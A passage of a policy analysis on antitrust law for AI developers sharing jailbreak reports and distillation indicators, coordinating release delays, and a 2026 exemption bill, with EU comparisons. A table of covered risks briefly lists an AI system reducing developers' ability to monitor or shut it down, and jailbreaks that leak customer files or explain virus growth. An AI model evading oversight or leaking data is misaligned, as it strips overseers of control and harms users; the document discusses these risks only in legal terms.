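The companies also have little need for this agreement. Each may refuse a customer on its own, and Anthropic already sells no commercial access to Claude in China. If the companies share indicators and then investigate separately, most real copiers should lose their accounts anyway. Separate investigations take longer, but they make it less likely that the other companies will repeat one company's mistake.

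None of the agreement's nine permitted uses allows members to decide together whom to serve. "Incident response" allows a company to prepare countermeasures, but the published wording doesn't suggest that members may choose them together.

Some countermeasures are much less dangerous than a boycott. Alder could send Birch a filter that recognises suspicious requests and let Birch decide whether to use it. Agreeing on how all products must behave would be riskier. The Forum says that developers typically hide their models' full written reasoning from users. If all six promised to keep it hidden, for example, they would be agreeing not to offer something that honest customers might want. Meserole's remarks suggest that the Forum had discussed neither kind of measure by June, which seems overcautious for the filter.

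### Restricting access to new models

The argument for AI companies restricting new models together is that copiers quickly target new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Limiting a new model to trusted customers for its first few months would delay such copying.

Restricting access to a model may achieve little if only one company does it. If three American companies have similar models and one sells its model to everyone, copiers can use that one. Just Security therefore argues that restricted releases would work against distillation only if companies coordinated them.

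Such an agreement has the same legal problem as the two labs' agreement to wait until June, because customers outside the trusted group would lose access. The companies would have a better defence if the restriction benefited customers, but a business that can't buy the new model doesn't benefit from the model being harder to copy.

Even if the government approved, any subscriber who had to wait for a new model could bring a claim like the one in the September slowdown case. AI users in Florida and California brought that case, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

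Under the agreement's published terms, a warning that a new model is dangerously good at hacking could count as information about a capability of concern, but the permitted uses don't include agreeing with competitors on which customers may buy the model. The companies would do better to decide separately, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or to respond separately to a government request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

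### How much copying explains

Open-weight models have moved closer to the leading closed ones. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that they trailed by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, according to Just Security. The midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5, but the ranges overlap, so the true change could be small.

Meserole told Congress that foreign models used to trail American ones by perhaps 12 to 18 months and now trailed by about 4 to 6 months. His figures compare countries, while the institute's compare open models with closed ones, so the two sets can't be combined.

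Neither estimate measures how much distillation contributed to the change. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that distillation had helped narrow the gap. In Hendrix's transcript he is more cautious, saying that an extensive system for copying American models had grown up over the same period and that he doesn't think the two facts are unrelated. Open-weight developers could also have caught up through published research, better training methods or more computing power, and some may not have copied anyone.

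The federal agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They report that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process). That is a lot for refining a model but very little for training one from scratch. DeepSeek, for example, reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Copied answers may still have been decisive later in training, when models learn to reason and use tools, but the number of tokens isn't enough to tell.

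EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) says that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. It adds that Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven labs based in China, up from the three it named in February. The growing number of accusations suggests that the practice is widespread, but it does not show how far behind these labs would be without it.

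Anthropic argues that the labs' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it supports export controls on advanced chips and wants to rebut the view that Chinese innovation has made those controls ineffective. The claim could still be true. A good test would compare similar models trained with and without the copied material, but probably only the accused companies have the data to do this.

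### Defence or protection from competition

Supporters of joint defence argue mainly that no company can see enough by itself. Anthropic wants a coordinated response by AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. FDD welcomes information sharing through the Forum, but warns that companies could be prosecuted for sharing large amounts of user data or information they use to set prices.

Sceptics suspect the companies are presenting a commercial problem as a security problem. Masnick (2026), in *frontier models*, compares the campaign against Chinese AI with the one against TikTok and accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He also describes an open letter, organised by Nvidia, against limits on such models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it came out, but Anthropic did not. The Forum's members therefore disagree publicly about how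 to treat some products that distillation helps create.

Cable proposed a different remedy to Congress, which was for the government to support the development of American frontier open-weight models. He said that the United States had none, and that American companies use Chinese open-weight models because those perform best for their purposes. American models would give customers an alternative to the copies, but they would not slow the spread of dangerous abilities and might speed it up.

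Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed their request in October as "moat-digging". Both criticisms were about a coordinated slowdown, whereas the administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate their defences against distillation.

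The sceptics' argument is strong against a joint refusal or a joint restriction on new models, because either would reduce customers' choices and could protect the largest developers from cheaper competitors. It is weak against sharing technical indicators, because a Chinese developer whose false accounts have been closed can still train its own model, give it away and undercut every member of the Forum.

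## Getting firmer legal protection

The member firms' lawyers have been cautious about discussing distillation, even where existing law probably allows it. Several procedures could give them more confidence. With most of these, a company learns only what one federal agency intends to do, which gives it little protection from private lawsuits like the one four subscribers filed in September 2026.

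### Notifying a joint research venture

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage competitors to do research together. The Act covers the exchange and analysis of research information, so a joint programme to test jailbreaks on several models could probably qualify. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, even if it has not notified the government.

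The companies can limit the damages they might owe by telling the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who they are and what the venture is for within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes a short notice, normally within 30 days, and nobody has to approve the venture. Customers who later win a case about conduct within the scope of the notice recover their actual losses instead of three times as much, before legal fees. But customers can still sue, and the government can still ask a court to stop the conduct.

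Just Security considers this route generally unavailable for AI security work, because formal contracts often don't suit such fast-moving research. That is true for an engineer who wants to call a competitor about a flaw found that morning. The Forum already has a contract, signed in March 2025, but the 90 days for filing a notice ended that June, and there is no public sign that the Forum filed one. It could still notify a new agreement, for example one that admits outside developers. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has filed notices under the Act, so the procedure isn't new to the industry.

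The Act would cover only part of the exchange. Testing jailbreaks looks like research, but circulating a list of suspicious accounts looks more like ordinary security work. An agreement to delay releases would get no protection, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how participants market their own products.

### Asking an agency first

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter by describing what it plans to do. The department then states its current enforcement intentions or declines to state any. It remains free to sue later, although it would rarely want to sue a company that had disclosed everything.

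One of these letters is a close precedent for the Forum. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, asked the department about a programme for energy companies to tell each other about threats to their computers and physical sites. The department did not intend to challenge it, partly because the programme's rules barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future products. Alder's lawyer removed much the same subjects from the report to Birch.

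The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion, which can come from the commissioners or their staff. If the commissioners withdraw their own opinion, they won't act against a company for what it did in good faith before the withdrawal, provided it disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly. A staff opinion doesn't bind the commissioners.

Neither document binds a state attorney general, a customer or a court. Both procedures cover only proposed conduct, so the Forum can't use them to get approval for an exchange that has been running since 2025. It could ask about its planned pilot with non-members, or about letting members discuss countermeasures against distillation. The agencies publish their answers, and no answer to the Forum is publicly known. Neither the Forum's May 2026 brief nor Meserole's testimony mentions one.

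Just Security's main objection is that answers often take months, which is too long for an urgent flaw. But the Forum doesn't need a letter for each jailbreak, because it could describe a standing procedure once, as the power institute did, and then follow it every day. The agencies can also answer faster when they choose to. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about public health work on Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

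A request for permission to delay a model would be much riskier than one about bug reports, because the companies would describe in writing an agreement that a plaintiff might call illegal. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the September plaintiffs already quote Amodei's and Altman's public remarks about a waiver.

### The rules for cyber threats

Companies had the same worry about ordinary cybersecurity a decade ago, when lawyers were advising them that warning competitors about attacks could raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. They reasoned that such information is usually technical, like the signature of a malicious program, which makes it very different from prices or business plans.

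The statement took effect at once, and companies could rely on it without filing anything. It describes how the two agencies analyse information sharing, but it can't stop a private suit. By analogy, it gives the Forum considerable support for sharing network addresses and attack methods, but none for sharing release dates.

In December 2015 Congress went further by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, private companies can exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating federal antitrust law, or state antitrust law consistent with it. They don't need permission, and the exemption is a defence against private plaintiffs as well as the government. According to Just Security, the Act made the legal limits far clearer, though it may not have changed them much.

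The Forum says its agreement lets members share "cyber-threat indicators," among other things. The Act uses nearly the same term, so whoever drafted the agreement may well have had this exemption in mind.

It is less clear which AI risks the exemption covers. Just Security says it doesn't cover the current set of risks. That is probably right for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus, because the Act is about threats to computer systems and the information on them, and that jailbreak threatens people. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files fits the Act much better.

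Distillation falls between the two. Someone who uses thousands of false accounts to extract a model's abilities is arguably attacking the confidentiality of the developer's information. But the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A customer that signed up under its real name and then trained its own model on the answers may fall within that exclusion, at least if it used a consumer account.

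The exemption may also have expired. Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it only to 30 September 2026. In June, ArcaMax, a news site, reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were helping to delay a long-term renewal, and that a draft AI bill would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. Whether Congress has renewed it since September is unconfirmed. If the Act has expired, companies are still protected for what they shared while it was in force, but the exemption doesn't cover new exchanges.

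### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, a lawyer advising the Forum could start from the Justice Department and FTC's 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies then withdrew the guidelines as outdated, citing newer court decisions and changes in technology, and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law. The FTC voted three to two for the withdrawal, and one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the agency.

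The Forum probably lost little legal protection when the guidelines were withdrawn. Their safety zone covered only collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market, and the six member firms almost certainly have more than that. The Forum's lawyers did lose an official explanation of how the agencies weigh information exchanges, which they could have shown to worried executives.

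The agencies later asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute were among those urging them to address AI security, according to Just Security. In July 2026 the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). As of August they had issued nothing on AI security, according to Just Security, and in November experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still asking for guidance. No replacement is publicly known as of early December.

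Guidance could help routine sharing a lot with little effort. The agencies could adapt their 2014 statement to cover jailbreaks and account indicators. But like the 2014 statement, the guidance wouldn't bind the people most likely to sue.

### The bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to address that weakness. Robert Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law if they concern one of six risks.

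| Covered risk | What AI might do or suffer |
|---|---|
| Hostile states | China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, develops or deploys it in a way that significantly threatens national security |
| Weapons | It substantially helps someone develop or use a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon |
| Infrastructure | It disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant impact on security, public health or safety |
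| Loss of oversight | It substantially reduces the ability of developers or authorities to monitor, restrict or shut it down |
| Self-improvement | It improves AI autonomously and so creates a substantial risk of one of the above |
| Unauthorised access | Someone gains access that creates a substantial risk of one of the above, or that benefits one of the four states |

The first exemption would let two or more companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, where "assistance" includes software, data and staff. Alder could therefore send Birch a warning along with its filter for suspicious requests. The exemption isn't restricted to the Forum's members, so SpaceXAI or a start-up could use it too.

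The second covers agreements to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI. It would cover the agreement between the two labs that wanted to wait until June, which would probably be illegal under existing law. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

#### What a company would have to prove

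The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a customer could still sue, and the company would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The purpose still counts as exclusive if other purposes make up no more than an insubstantial part of the action.

This would be easy to show for most jailbreak reports. It would be harder for distillation, because stopping a rival from copying a model also protects sales. A plaintiff would ask for internal messages, and one from a sales director celebrating the loss of a cheap competitor could seriously weaken the defence.

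The definition of a hostile state creates another difficulty, because several of the Chinese developers accused of copying are private companies. To be protected, a member that shared information about one of them would have to prove that the Chinese state owned, controlled or directed it, or show that the copying created another covered risk, such as giving criminals a model that is very good at hacking. A member that reported a European start-up for copying a customer service model would probably have no protection.

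Under the bill, a company that receives information would also have to use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The Forum's agreement already limits use on paper, but the Forum hasn't described any access lists or logs. The bill would give members a strong reason to keep them, because a recipient without controls would lose its exemption.

#### Gaps in the wording

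The bill's protection for sharing doesn't permit price fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 Act has a similar list, but it also mentions customer lists and information about future competitive planning, which the new bill leaves out.

Each omission has a plausible reason. Companies may need to name a suspected copier who is also a customer, and a warning about a dangerous unreleased model necessarily reveals something about future products. Members would still have to prove that security was their only purpose. Even so, customer identities and future products are two of the most sensitive kinds of information that competitors can exchange, and the bill would be better if it allowed them to be shared only as far as the security purpose requires.

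The bill bans boycotts only under its first exemption, which covers information sharing. Members could agree not to sell to a suspected copier, notify the Justice Department that they were limiting the "deployment" or "use" of their models, and argue that the second exemption covered the agreement. Congress could close this gap by applying the list of prohibitions to both exemptions.

The notice requirement for delays is also light. The companies don't have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice secret, which makes sense if it describes a new way to attack a power grid, but customers might not know why every leading model was late.

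The Justice Department could ask a court for an injunction if the companies' conduct violated antitrust law. The exemption wouldn't prevent an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that their conduct was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, the department might argue that a six-month delay by American developers would let Chinese developers take the lead.

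Latta had offered an earlier version as an amendment to a larger bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. It also denied the exemption if either agency found that the companies weren't acting in good faith or were unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. The July bill removes the FTC's role and leaves these questions to a court. Companies get more certainty because an official couldn't cancel their protection, but the government has less control over a joint delay.

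#### Where the bill stands

The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no later action as of late August. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) shows the Senate version with the Senate Judiciary Committee. The House bill has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), so its support is bipartisan but still limited.

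Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. It is unconfirmed whether that provision survived the later negotiations, and no exemption is known to have become law by early December.

### Three acts compared

This table shows how each protection applies to a jailbreak report, a list of accounts that seem to be copying a model, and an agreement to postpone a release.

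| Protection | Sharing a jailbreak | Sharing distillation indicators | Agreeing to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research notice | Possible; limits damages | Doubtful, unless part of joint research | None |
| Business review letter | Good prospects for a new exchange; private suits remain possible | Good prospects if limited to technical data; private suits remain possible | A favourable answer is unlikely |
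| FTC advisory opinion | As above | As above | As above |
| 2014 statement | Helpful by analogy | Close fit for technical data | None |
| 2015 Act, if in force | Depends on whether the flaw threatens a computer system | Good argument for false accounts, weak for a mere breach of terms | None |
| 2026 bill, if passed | Covered if linked to a listed risk | Covered if linked to a listed risk and security is the exclusive purpose | Covered after notice, if security is the exclusive purpose |

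### For and against an exemption

The best evidence that a new law is needed is that lawyers have prevented useful work. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious in-house lawyers would be unlikely to allow much cooperation between ordinary employees of competing companies. The prediction was partly wrong, since the Forum's members signed an agreement the following year and have exchanged jailbreaks under it. But the agreement took about a year to prepare, and in June 2026 the members still hadn't discussed how to counter distillation.

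The Law Reform Institute developed a proposal for such a law in 2025 and advised the sponsors on the bill. People who work through the institute wrote the Just Security article, so they are defending something close to their own design. The article's strongest point is that agency guidance can't stop private plaintiffs from suing. It also notes that 20 months passed between the 2014 statement and the 2015 Act, and argues that AI is developing too fast for Congress to take that long again.

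The government might welcome some agreements to delay the release of new models. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to submit them for voluntary review up to 30 days before release, although earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. Several companies might be willing to give the government longer, but each would lose sales if it waited alone. Agreeing to wait together would remove that disadvantage and give officials more time to test the models.

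Supporters also expect an exemption to remove an excuse. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk can no longer use that risk to justify staying silent. This is a fair point about companies whose lawyers really are the obstacle, but an exemption wouldn't make a company share a flaw it wants to hide for commercial reasons.

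Most experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel prefer guidance to an exemption. One member thought a business review letter would suit the problem well, but had little confidence in today's agencies. Another preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That also makes guidance less reliable for the Forum, whose lawyers have already seen one set of guidelines withdrawn.

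Other critics object to the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Ferguson has voiced similar distrust, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), but he offered it as a personal opinion and noted that the president sets federal AI policy.

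These critics were responding mainly to the slowdown that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Law360 reports that AI companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The July bill predates that campaign and is in some ways narrower. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor", which accurately describes the half that covers sharing. The other half allows competitors to restrict the training and release of AI indefinitely, and less public-spirited companies can be expected to use it too.

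Congress could protect the sharing of information about attacks separately from joint delays. The case for protecting information sharing is strong, the 2015 Act provides a tested model, and customers lose little if companies share a few unnecessary reports. A joint delay keeps a product from customers, so it needs closer supervision than a letter to the Justice Department would provide. A short time limit, official approval and later publication of the notice would make abuse much harder.

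Existing law offers some government-supervised routes to protection. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, and the participants get a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that the aim couldn't reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. The procedure could in principle cover a delay, but it would need a willing administration, which the companies may not have.

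State governments can also allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026). The legal basis goes back to *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court allowed California to run a programme that restricted raisin sales. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a state must clearly adopt the policy of displacing competition and actively supervise what the companies do. So California couldn't just tell developers to arrange their own delays. A state official would need real power to review and reject them, and a court might still doubt that one state can authorise a delay for customers in all the others.

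### European law

An American exemption wouldn't protect the members' European business. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements, "concerted practices" and decisions by trade associations that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and customers can sue for damages in national courts.

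A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, and exchanging information can be enough. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), mobile phone operators had discussed cutting their payments to dealers at a single meeting. The EU's Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough, and that a company that stays in the market after such an exchange is presumed to have used what it learned unless it proves otherwise.

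So if Alder's engineer mentioned a release date, Birch would have a legal problem even if it had only listened. Its safest response would be to object clearly, make sure nobody used the date and record that it had done both. The technical part of the report would be much less worrying, because the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, concentrate on commercially sensitive information such as prices, capacity and future plans.

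Article 101 has its own exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress. The companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains. If sharing jailbreaks restricted competition at all, it could probably meet these conditions. A joint delay would be hard to justify, because the companies would have to show that neither waiting separately nor obeying a government order would work.

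Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US waiver and "Europe has nobody to ask". This is only a slight exaggeration. Companies have had to assess their own agreements since 2004, when the EU abolished its system of advance approval. The Commission can still give informal guidance on novel questions, as it did for medicine suppliers during the pandemic, but it chooses which requests to answer and its letters don't bind courts.

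A European case about cars shows how technical cooperation can break competition law. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and reached an understanding that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks. AI developers could likewise share a test for dangerous abilities with little legal risk in the EU, but an agreement to hold back models would limit technical development, which Article 101 expressly mentions.
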